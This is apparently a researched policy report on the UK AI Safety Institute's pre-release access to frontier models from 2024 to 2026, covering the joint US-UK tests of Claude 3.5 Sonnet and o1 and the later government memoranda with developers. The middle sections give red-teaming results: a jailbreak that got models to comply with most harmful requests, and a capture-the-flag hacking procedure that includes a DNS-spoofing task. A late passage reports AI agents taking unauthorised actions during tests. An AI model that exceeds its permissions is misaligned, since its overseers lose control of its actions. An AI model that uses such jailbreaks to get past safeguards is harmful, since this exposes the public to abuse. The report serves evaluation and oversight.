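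These were better questions than the one the press had been asking. A company can give AISI a model and then ignore AISI's findings, and a count of models tested would not show that. Asking for reasons would also have distinguished companies that refused from those still negotiating.

For its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide. DSIT did not reply. Ministers had already reserved the right to withhold most of what the committee wanted. On 9 May, Viscount Camrose, answering for DSIT in the House of Lords, said that AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering whether they included proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

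Labour won the election in July, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's response on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's own report. *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government addressed all 62 of the committee's recommendations. The government said that AISI was working with multiple developers and with safety institutes abroad, but that many details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. It also promised to give AISI a statutory basis.

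*Governance of AI*, a summary by a second law firm, Wiggin, also says the government was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. Clifford had told the committee 14 months earlier that officials were negotiating such agreements, and some must still have been missing or incomplete in January 2025.

Neither summary mentions a list of models, an account of changes developers had made or declined to make, or the name of any developer that had refused. Judging by these summaries, the government gave a reason for keeping the details secret but did not answer the committee's specific questions. Some of the answers were already public by then, because AISI and the US institute had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

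Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for not discussing a model before its release, when even its existence may be confidential, but a much weaker one once the model is on sale. In January 2025, the government could have said whether AISI had tested Claude 3 before its March 2024 release without revealing anything about Anthropic's plans to competitors. Naming a company that had refused would have been awkward because AISI depended on that company's goodwill for access to its next model.

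### Why access was missing

Slow negotiation fits the evidence best, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford described unfinished talks in November 2023. The February story was about the length and consequences of tests, the kind of terms negotiators have to settle. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in April 2024 that the company was working with AISI on how governments might test models before release, and that this was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Both companies eventually took part. According to Hersey, officials said in November 2024 that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading".

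AISI probably caused some of the delay itself. It was a few months old, and it did not publish its approach to testing until February 2024, a month before Anthropic released Claude 3. With 23 researchers, it could not have tested every major model thoroughly, even if all the companies had cooperated.

But slow negotiations favoured the companies. They lost nothing by leaving the talks unfinished, because they could release a model whenever it was ready. If they released it before agreeing terms, AISI lost its chance to test it before the public had it. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of refusing access by delaying instead.

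There is little direct evidence of outright refusal. According to the committee, Politico claimed that companies had not yet granted access. The government never publicly accused a company of refusing, but it relied heavily on the companies' cooperation and might not have publicized a refusal. Refusal is most plausible for Meta, though the evidence does not show that Meta had turned AISI down. Officials did not include Meta among the companies they named in November 2024, and they said they wanted to work with more companies. Hersey reported that this would be easier once AISI had legislation behind it.

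Meta is also the company with the best-documented preference for the US institute. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said in April 2024 that AI companies could not go through a separate process in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. His position was consistent with the Bletchley statement, which gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. The pattern Politico reported also fits home-country testing, since the one developer that had given AISI access had its headquarters in London.

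The timing makes this explanation less likely for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported their agreements with the US institute on 29 August, four months after Politico's article. In April they had no announced American arrangement to prefer, though they may have been holding back until they had one.

An agreement with the Americans did not shut Britain out either. The two governments had formed a partnership in April, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said their institutes would work together on international standards for testing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the US institute planned to collaborate with AISI on safety feedback to the two companies. The American agreements may well have made British access easier, because companies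 could deal with both institutes in one exercise. The companies' preference for their own government probably affected which government they signed with first more than whether Britain got access to their models.

The remaining possibility is that AISI had tested more models than outsiders knew. It certainly kept some tests secret, since it never named the model it had tested by the time of the Budget. It also said from the start that it would publish only selected results, so a lack of published results for a model is poor evidence that AISI did not test it. AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024. If these included the five public ones from April, there were 11 others, but officials did not say how many of those it had tested before release, or when.

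However, secret tests would make Politico's article wrong, and the government had several opportunities to say so. Donelan or her successor could have told MPs, without identifying any model or company, that more than one company had given AISI an unreleased model by April 2024. Instead, DSIT did not answer Computer Weekly's question, and the January 2025 response cited commercial sensitivity. An anonymous claim that the press was mistaken is weak evidence when ministers, who knew the facts and had a strong motive to correct the story, did not make it in public.

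## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, AISI named two models that it had tested with the US institute before release. They were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes published their findings on Sonnet on 19 November and on o1 on 18 December, so customers had been using Sonnet for four weeks and o1 for about two before they could read the results.

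The word "joint" slightly overstates how closely the US and UK institutes worked together on these tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks and pointed out that the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". The institutes compared methods and shared some materials, but each wrote up its own findings.

### The agreements behind the tests

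The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, consider exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They also intended to share information, subject to national laws and contracts.

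The memorandum gave neither government a right of access to any company's unreleased models, and the planned joint test did not require one. The reference to contracts also meant that a developer could use its access agreement with one institute to stop that institute from sharing results with the other. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other", but the companies' terms limited how far they could do so.

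On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US institute's separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the institute's parent body.) Each memorandum provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint work on measuring and reducing risks. TechRepublic described the memoranda as not legally binding. The companies had some reason to show that voluntary cooperation worked, since, as Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted, California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly.

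In its announcement, NIST said that AISI would help give feedback to the two companies, but didn't say that AISI would receive models through the US institute.

### Whether Britain had access in its own right

The best evidence for Anthropic predates the American agreements. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that AISI had tested a "near-final model" before release and shared the results with the US institute. A forum post, also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes the passage. The US institute did not sign its agreement with Anthropic until two months later, so in this case Britain had the access and passed information to the Americans. The disclosure also shows that Anthropic gave AISI an unreleased model within about two months of Politico's article.

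The post argued that AISI's access in June had been as shallow as possible, on the grounds that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The inference is weak because companies often kept the terms of access private. But Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, which gives the argument some support.

The joint report on the upgraded Claude also suggests that Britain had separate access. It describes the two institutes' plans for further tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", which implies that both institutes had such agreements and that Anthropic was not the only company involved. AISI also ran its own private tests on both models, which it could not have done with only a copy of the American results.

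The position with OpenAI is less clear. AISI plainly had working access to o1, but the report does not state whether permission came from a British contract, the American memorandum or both. The reference to several companies makes a British contract likely, but that reference does not show whether OpenAI would have given AISI the same version at the same time without the US institute's involvement.

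### The test of the upgraded Claude

The institutes described their tests of Claude in a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested a pre-release version during "a limited period of access" and warned that an updated version might perform differently. Before running the full tests, they tried a small set of practice tasks, then looked for and fixed faults in their own software that might be holding the model back.

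The report does not set out the terms of access, but most of them can be inferred from its methods. The testers sent the model prompts, adjusted how random its answers were and connected it to software tools. They reported no fine-tuning and no work on the model's internals. The US institute also had a helpful-only version of the model, which it used to grade answers to harmful requests because the ordinary model might have refused. The US institute did not report using this version to measure what Claude could do, and AISI did not report using one at all.

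The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes also tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. All three were already public, so the comparison gave officials an idea of how much the new model would add to what people could already do. The testers had tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models, which made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement but made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

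Only the US institute published results on biology. AISI also had findings but was "not publishing" them "at this time". The US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. When given software for analysing genetic data, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables and did worse on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and the cloning of DNA.

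AISI tested the new version's safeguards with a jailbreak that it had built for the June version, using a publicly known technique, and had not changed since. On a public set of harmful requests, Claude complied with 77.8% at the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. AISI also used requests for help with crimes from a private set that it had written in consultation with the Home Office. Claude complied with 71.8% of these at the first attempt and 85.3% within five.

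The jailbreak hardly changed Claude's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. Some other jailbreaks make a model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. A simple template also worked when Claude was acting as an agent, raising its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

The US institute used AISI's jailbreak and got similar results. It scored the helpfulness of Claude's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, but at least half scored 4 or 5 with each of the four jailbreaks it tried.

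In one sign of improvement, another attack got the new version to comply with only 19% of requests within 20 attempts, compared with 53% for the June version, although AISI called this result exploratory. Overall, AISI judged that the safeguards in the version it tested "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. The institutes did not assess other defences a company might have, such as monitoring its customers' accounts.

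### How a hacking test produces a score

Both institutes tested the models' hacking skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a random string of characters, the flag, hidden in a computer system. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The US institute used 40 public ones from professional-level competitions.

One of AISI's private challenges involved the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. The model had to plant a false entry in it, so that people looking for one site would end up at another address. An attempt at a challenge like this works as follows:

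1. The testers build an isolated virtual environment that contains the flag, and write a short prompt asking the model to find it.
2. Their software sends the model the prompt, a list of tools and a record of everything the model has done so far.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command, such as a search for other machines on the network.
4. The software runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.
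5. The cycle repeats until the model submits the flag or reaches a limit, which the US institute set at 100 messages.
6. The testers run the whole challenge ten times.

Claude failed the website-address challenge in all ten automated attempts. A tester then worked through it with the model, helping when it got stuck. Claude found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with help. It would have received the same automated score of zero if it had understood nothing about the challenge.

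The institutes used the ten attempts at each challenge to calculate Pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, and Pass@10, the share of challenges solved at least once. Claude solved one of the American challenges, "skilift", in four attempts out of ten, which counted as 0.4 towards Pass@1 and as a full success towards Pass@10. Over all 40 challenges, its Pass@1 was 26.5% and its Pass@10 was 32.5%. Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked and retry if it has not.

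These percentages can make small differences look large. Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), and o1-preview solved 14 (35%). On AISI's 14 "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges, which require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience, the new Claude solved five (36%) and the June version four (29%). The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

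### The test of o1

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 without all the safeguards planned for the public release. According to the second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), this version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, then reran the full tests. Access was again for "a limited period". The institutes reported no fine-tuning, no work on the model's internals and no use of a helpful-only o1.

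The o1 test covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes didn't explain this omission, though testing unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the public product. They compared o1 with the same three models as before, plus the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The clearest improvement was in the American hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of the 40 at least once, including every challenge that any of the other models had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, although the first human team to solve it in the original competition took 42 minutes. Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped review records of the model's attempts.

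In biology, o1 scored below human experts on most of the American question sets. It matched them on cloning when the US institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Its scores generally fell when the institute removed the multiple-choice options, though many of the wrong answers were out by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. AISI again kept its biology findings private.

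AISI found little improvement in its published tests. The table gives the main scores for both models, each beside the best score among the comparison models in the same report. The hacking scores are Pass@10.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US institute) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
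| Hacking, "apprentice" level (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US institute) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 has two scores at apprentice level because the report is inconsistent. The summary of the hacking tests gives 46%, while the detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give 36%. The detailed results refer to 13 challenges at that level, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%.

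The faults in the early version probably lowered some of o1's scores. In one group of AISI's tasks, the model had to use external tools that might be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier and supposedly weaker model. The known trouble with tools is a more likely cause of such a large gap than a real loss of ability. AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities, given "the time constraints and limitations" of the exercise.

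The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. Both reports used the same June version of Claude as a comparison model. On the American machine-learning tasks, its average score was 46% in the detailed results of the November report and 30% in December, after the US institute changed the time and message limits and the number of attempts. That 16-point drop is larger than most of the differences in the table.

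These results are now mainly of historical interest. By June 2026, Anthropic had published the *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), which describes a much later Sonnet model, itself less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models.

### What was new to the developers

Neither report compares the institutes' findings with the developers' own, so the best available comparison is of what each side tested. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the company's tests for harmful answers, jailbreaks, false statements and bias, and work by outside experts. It mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of o1 but omits their results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the institutes' tests, and a separate assessment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

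The US institute relied mostly on public tests, which the companies could have run themselves. But neither company could have tested its model on AISI's 32 private hacking challenges, and Anthropic could not have used AISI's private set of criminal requests, unless AISI had shared them. AISI's scores on these tests were therefore almost certainly new to the companies.

The scores may have taught the developers little. In the hacking tests, both models performed about as well as others already on sale. Anthropic already knew that jailbreaks could defeat safeguards, and the institutes described their results as consistent with earlier research. The most useful finding for Anthropic was probably that an attack built for its June model still worked, unchanged, on the October one. It is unclear from the report whether Anthropic had known about that attack.

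*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, an article by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the Claude results on biology and safeguards showed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions. That is fair for safeguards but goes too far for biology, where the published evidence came from multiple-choice questions about ordinary research. AISI's unpublished biology results might support the group's view or undermine it. They may also have been the most valuable thing the companies received, since governments have access to expertise on biological weapons that private companies lack.

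### Changes before release, and the time available

The institutes gave each company their initial findings before it released its model, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the corresponding summary for o1 confirm. The publications do not record any change that either company made as a result or that officials requested. OpenAI already planned to add more safeguards to o1, so a difference between the tested and public versions would not show that the tests had any effect.

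The institutes could have answered part of this question by trying the same jailbreaks on the public version of Claude. They used that version as a comparison in the o1 tests, but only to measure its abilities, so those tests don't show whether Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. The institutes also stated that their results should not be taken as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release, so the companies had no official verdict to act on.

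The institutes also did not say how many days they had for testing. If the US institute got access to the upgraded Claude only after signing its agreement on 29 August, it had less than eight weeks before the release. AISI could have started earlier because it already had dealings with Anthropic. The o1 report gives no starting date for either institute.

AISI seems to have had little time for these tests. Most of its published work on the two models was automated testing, which it later estimated to be the quickest kind. For Claude, it added some expert probing of challenges the model had failed. For o1, it wrote that with more time it could have done more probing by hand. It left to future exercises any studies of how much a model helps human attackers.

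## The 2025 memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on terms that neither the government nor the companies published. In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The government published these memoranda, which deal mostly with public services, science and economic growth. Each contains a short passage on work with AISI, but only Google DeepMind's mentions giving AISI access to frontier models.

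### The three texts

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July. DSIT published it without the signatories' names, but OpenAI (2025) announced that Kyle had signed it with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

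By December Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and she signed the next memorandum with Demis Hassabis. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* (2025) is the longest of the three and the only one with "security" in its title. It is also the only one with an end date, 36 months after the last signature, or about December 2028. The government's counterparty is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

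| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 February, published 14 February | Published 21 July | Published 11 December |
| Signatories | Peter Kyle, Dario Amodei | None printed (Kyle and Sam Altman, according to OpenAI) | Liz Kendall, Demis Hassabis |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Public services | Explore AI tools for government information and services online | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum |
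| Infrastructure | Explore "securing the supply chain" for advanced AI and future infrastructure | May explore a role in AI Growth Zones and new research facilities | Support automated laboratories |
| Work with AISI | Continue research on capabilities and security risks | May expand the existing partnership | Deepen joint research on safety, security and resilience |
| Information to be shared | Economic Index data on how people use AI | Possibly a new "technical information sharing programme" | Exchange on capabilities and impacts, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress" |
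| AISI's access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding |

### What the companies offered AISI

Anthropic and DSIT wrote that they "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI, to understand what AI systems can do and reduce the security risks. The wording is firm but commits them only to carry on as before. The only source of data in the memorandum is the Economic Index, which Anthropic had already released when it announced the memorandum. For the index, Anthropic analyses anonymised conversations with Claude to study the effects of AI on work. Officials could use it to see which kinds of work people were giving to Claude, but not to learn about the company's next model.

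OpenAI's memorandum covers more subjects but makes weaker commitments. It says the company and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and security risks, but lists all the specific activities after the words "this may include". These are the information sharing programme, work to deepen knowledge of models across government, research on safety, and the development of safeguards. A good information sharing programme could tell officials things they can't learn by testing a finished model, such as the timing of the next release or early results from a model still in training. The text leaves open whether the programme would exist, what OpenAI would share, and how often. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

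Google DeepMind agreed to an "enhanced technical information exchange" with AISI on subjects including economic effects, emerging security risks and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". The last of these is closest to AISI's founding purpose of sparing the country surprises. The most useful indicators would come from inside the company, such as how much of its research its own models now do. But the parties did not list any indicators, so Google DeepMind could satisfy the wording with benchmark scores it had already published.

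The same passage promises "priority technical access". Sunak had used the word "priority" in June 2023, and it was no better defined in 2025. "Technical" suggests more than the chat interface available to customers, but the memorandum does not contain the words "before release" or specify when access would begin, which version of a model AISI would receive, or whether Google could keep a record of the tests.

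The promise forms part of a sentence about joint research, so Google DeepMind may have had research in mind more than testing. The company's own account supports that reading. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, and that the new agreement broadened the partnership to "more foundational" research. They said the company would share models, data and ideas to speed this research up. They named three subjects:

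- ways of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers
- harm to users' wellbeing from models that are following instructions correctly
- simulated work tasks that might help to predict effects on the labour market

The government used "priority access" loosely elsewhere in the same deal. In its press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as Google DeepMind backs UK*, it promised British scientists priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, then said that DSIT and the company would "now work together to determine priority access". The two sides had therefore announced priority for scientists before deciding what it meant, and there is no sign that they had been more precise about the AI Security Institute (AISI). The press release did not mention AISI's access to frontier models. AISI has also told job applicants that it has "priority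 access to top models" in general, so the clause may describe an existing arrangement.

The clause still has some value, because Google DeepMind would find it harder to deny having offered access. The company's head signed a text that promised it, whereas in 2023 the claims that companies had promised access came from ministers and officials, and the companies never confirmed the details.

### Agreements with other companies

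DSIT signed two memoranda with the chip designer NVIDIA on 9 June 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity Technologies* (2025), NVIDIA offered universities software, computing power and training for research on mobile networks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) covers courses for students, public servants and other workers. Neither memorandum concerns information about frontier models.

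A week later the UK government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). Cohere, a Canadian developer, had signed a similar agreement with its own government. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* says both agreements cover public services, talent, AI security and research. That description is too general to show whether Cohere promised AISI anything about its models.

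The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), published in June, continued the series and built on a research partnership that ElevenLabs had formed with AISI in February. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, ElevenLabs was working with AISI before it signed a wider agreement with the government.

### Separate access agreements

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are both "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and Google DeepMind's is without prejudice to "existing or future binding agreements". This means the memoranda don't alter rights or duties under any contract. For instance, if OpenAI had signed a contract to let AISI use a model for four weeks, it could not cite the memorandum as a reason to stop after two.

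The clause is therefore compatible with separate access agreements, but it does not prove that they exist. A careful lawyer would include it even if the parties had signed nothing else. The binding agreements could also be confidentiality terms or contracts for software. The NVIDIA memoranda have nothing to do with testing frontier models, yet they too are "without prejudice" to "signed agreements", so the clause looks like standard drafting.

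The access that the AI Security Institute (AISI) received is better evidence. In 2025, AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that they had not made public. Neither company's memorandum provides for this, so AISI must have obtained permission another way, perhaps through a contract, an exchange of letters or a fresh decision for each model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote in September 2026 of "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", which is consistent with all three.

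The wording of the memoranda is also a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI deep access in 2025 without promising it in the published texts. Google DeepMind promised it after a public quarrel earlier that year over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Members of Parliament tried several times to find out more. In October 2025, Narayan told one MP that AISI had tested more than 30 models since it was founded, in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. That description doesn't rule out contracts, since companies can sign them voluntarily. In January 2026, another MP cited AISI's early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 and asked about other companies' models. Narayan refused to give a running commentary, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

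That answer is hard to reconcile with the government's practice. By then, AISI and the companies had named several models that AISI had tested, and ministers named more later in 2026 when it suited them. A case-by-case policy may be reasonable, since a company might object to one disclosure and welcome another, but it also lets the government publicise successful cooperation and stay silent about the rest.

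None of these questions were directly about whether binding access agreements existed, how many there were or when they expired. No freedom-of-information request appears to have revealed such an agreement. Ministers could say how many there are without disclosing a commercial secret.

Parliament also had trouble meeting AISI itself. Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee he chaired had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI then offered a date during a parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable.

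### The commercial arrangements

The clearest product of the Anthropic memorandum is an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and test it, using Claude. The assistant would first help people looking for work by giving career advice, finding training and directing them to the right services. It would remember earlier conversations unless the user opted out. Anthropic called the project one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum. The company's engineers were to work alongside civil servants so that the government could eventually maintain the system on its own.

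OpenAI was already a supplier to the government when it signed its memorandum. Officials had used its models to build a chatbot that advised small businesses and a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations. By March 2026 the company was also working with the Ministry of Justice to help businesses use AI.

The OpenAI memorandum also raised the possibility of data centres. *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* (Bathgate, July 2025) noted that none of the companies had yet followed their agreements with investment in British AI infrastructure. In September OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data centre project with NVIDIA and the British company Nscale. The UK government expected part of the project to be at Cobalt Park, in a new AI Growth Zone in north-east England. The partners planned to install 8,000 specialised chips at first and up to 31,000 over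 time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK as energy costs and copyright rules block the path* (2026).

OpenAI paused the Stargate UK project in April 2026 and gave no date for restarting it. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The pause did not break the memorandum, because OpenAI had agreed only to look for ways to help with infrastructure.

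Google DeepMind's commercial plans were broader. Besides Gemini for Government and the version of Gemini for schools, the company planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where researchers would use robots and Gemini to look for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. The memorandum created no financial commitments.

In February 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that work on the Google DeepMind memorandum was "still in its early phases for many commitments", including those on datasets (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026). In March, ministers still expected the laboratory to open that year.

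An MP asked the same month whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with any of the three companies. Narayan named none and referred the MP to the published texts. He cited the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice as examples of progress. He offered no commercial example for Google DeepMind and did not mention OpenAI's information sharing programme. That programme was the most important part of OpenAI's memorandum for AISI, so his silence suggests that it had produced little the government wanted to advertise, though it may also have been running in confidence.

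### Dependence on the companies

Criticism of the memoranda was loudest after the OpenAI deal and at first focused mainly on data. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted the government to disclose which public data OpenAI could use for training. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group, accused Kyle of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* also pointed out that the agreement included no measures of success.

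DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. In September 2025 Narayan added, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), that the partnership did not commit the government to any spending. Both statements match the memorandum's text, but they don't cover what a later contract might allow. DSIT said only that future decisions would go through the usual processes.

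Another complaint was that the government favoured large foreign companies. UKAI, a trade body, criticised Kyle's focus on them. He replied that he would "not apologize for meeting the technology companies", because it was his job. In March 2026 an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements were with companies headquartered in Britain. Narayan gave no number in his reply, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic and said that all had a "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK".

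Kyle also defended partnership more broadly, arguing that it would give Britain "agency" over how the technology developed. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, set out a similar goal, defining sovereignty as the ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how the country uses it. It concluded that the government's approach could not yet deliver this.

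AISI faces a conflict of interest inside government. When DSIT signed the memoranda, it was responsible for testing the companies' models and was also asking the same companies for investment and help with public services. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre has a reason to avoid a public argument with it about access. Google DeepMind's memorandum covers conflicts of interest only in future purchasing, and has no equivalent provision to protect AISI's judgement.

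There is no public evidence that a commercial deal led AISI to soften a finding, and there is some evidence against it. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 such actions in 122 test runs. Both companies were working on public services for the government at the time. Any pressure is more likely to have affected what ministers said about gaps in access, which they almost never discussed.

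People moving between government and the companies added to the unease. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit, joined Anthropic in a global lobbying role in September 2026. He initially meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September, when the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked what checks the government had made. Neither letter alleges that he favoured Anthropic while working on access for the government.

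In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a few weeks, which, ITPro reported, in effect barred foreign users. The restriction strengthened the argument about dependence more than anything in the memoranda did, because it showed that the US government could cut off British customers at short notice, whatever Anthropic had agreed with DSIT.

In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, a minister replied to concerns about dependence by citing £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The money may eventually give the government more choice. In the meantime, it could use several developers, as it had with Redbox, a tool that let civil servants choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Using several suppliers protects the government if one fails, but not if a decision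 in Washington affects all three.

### Access to new models in 2026

AISI kept its access after the June restrictions, at least for a time. In April it had tested Anthropic's Mythos and found it substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before. Ministers used this result in a UK government letter warning businesses. The minister in the Lords said that AISI had also had access to Fable before its release. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

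Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a British test was therefore a surprise. De Zoete told Byrne that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release. Anthropic had thus treated AISI like any other foreign body. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That claim is doubtful, given 2024 reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet provided any unreleased models.

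British officials feared that reviews of frontier models would become "the sole province of Washington", in the words of Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times report, says some officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. It adds that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

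The suspicion became more plausible two weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, a senior US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro. If the report is right, AISI might still receive the models, but only after American authorities had tested them and possibly after their public release.

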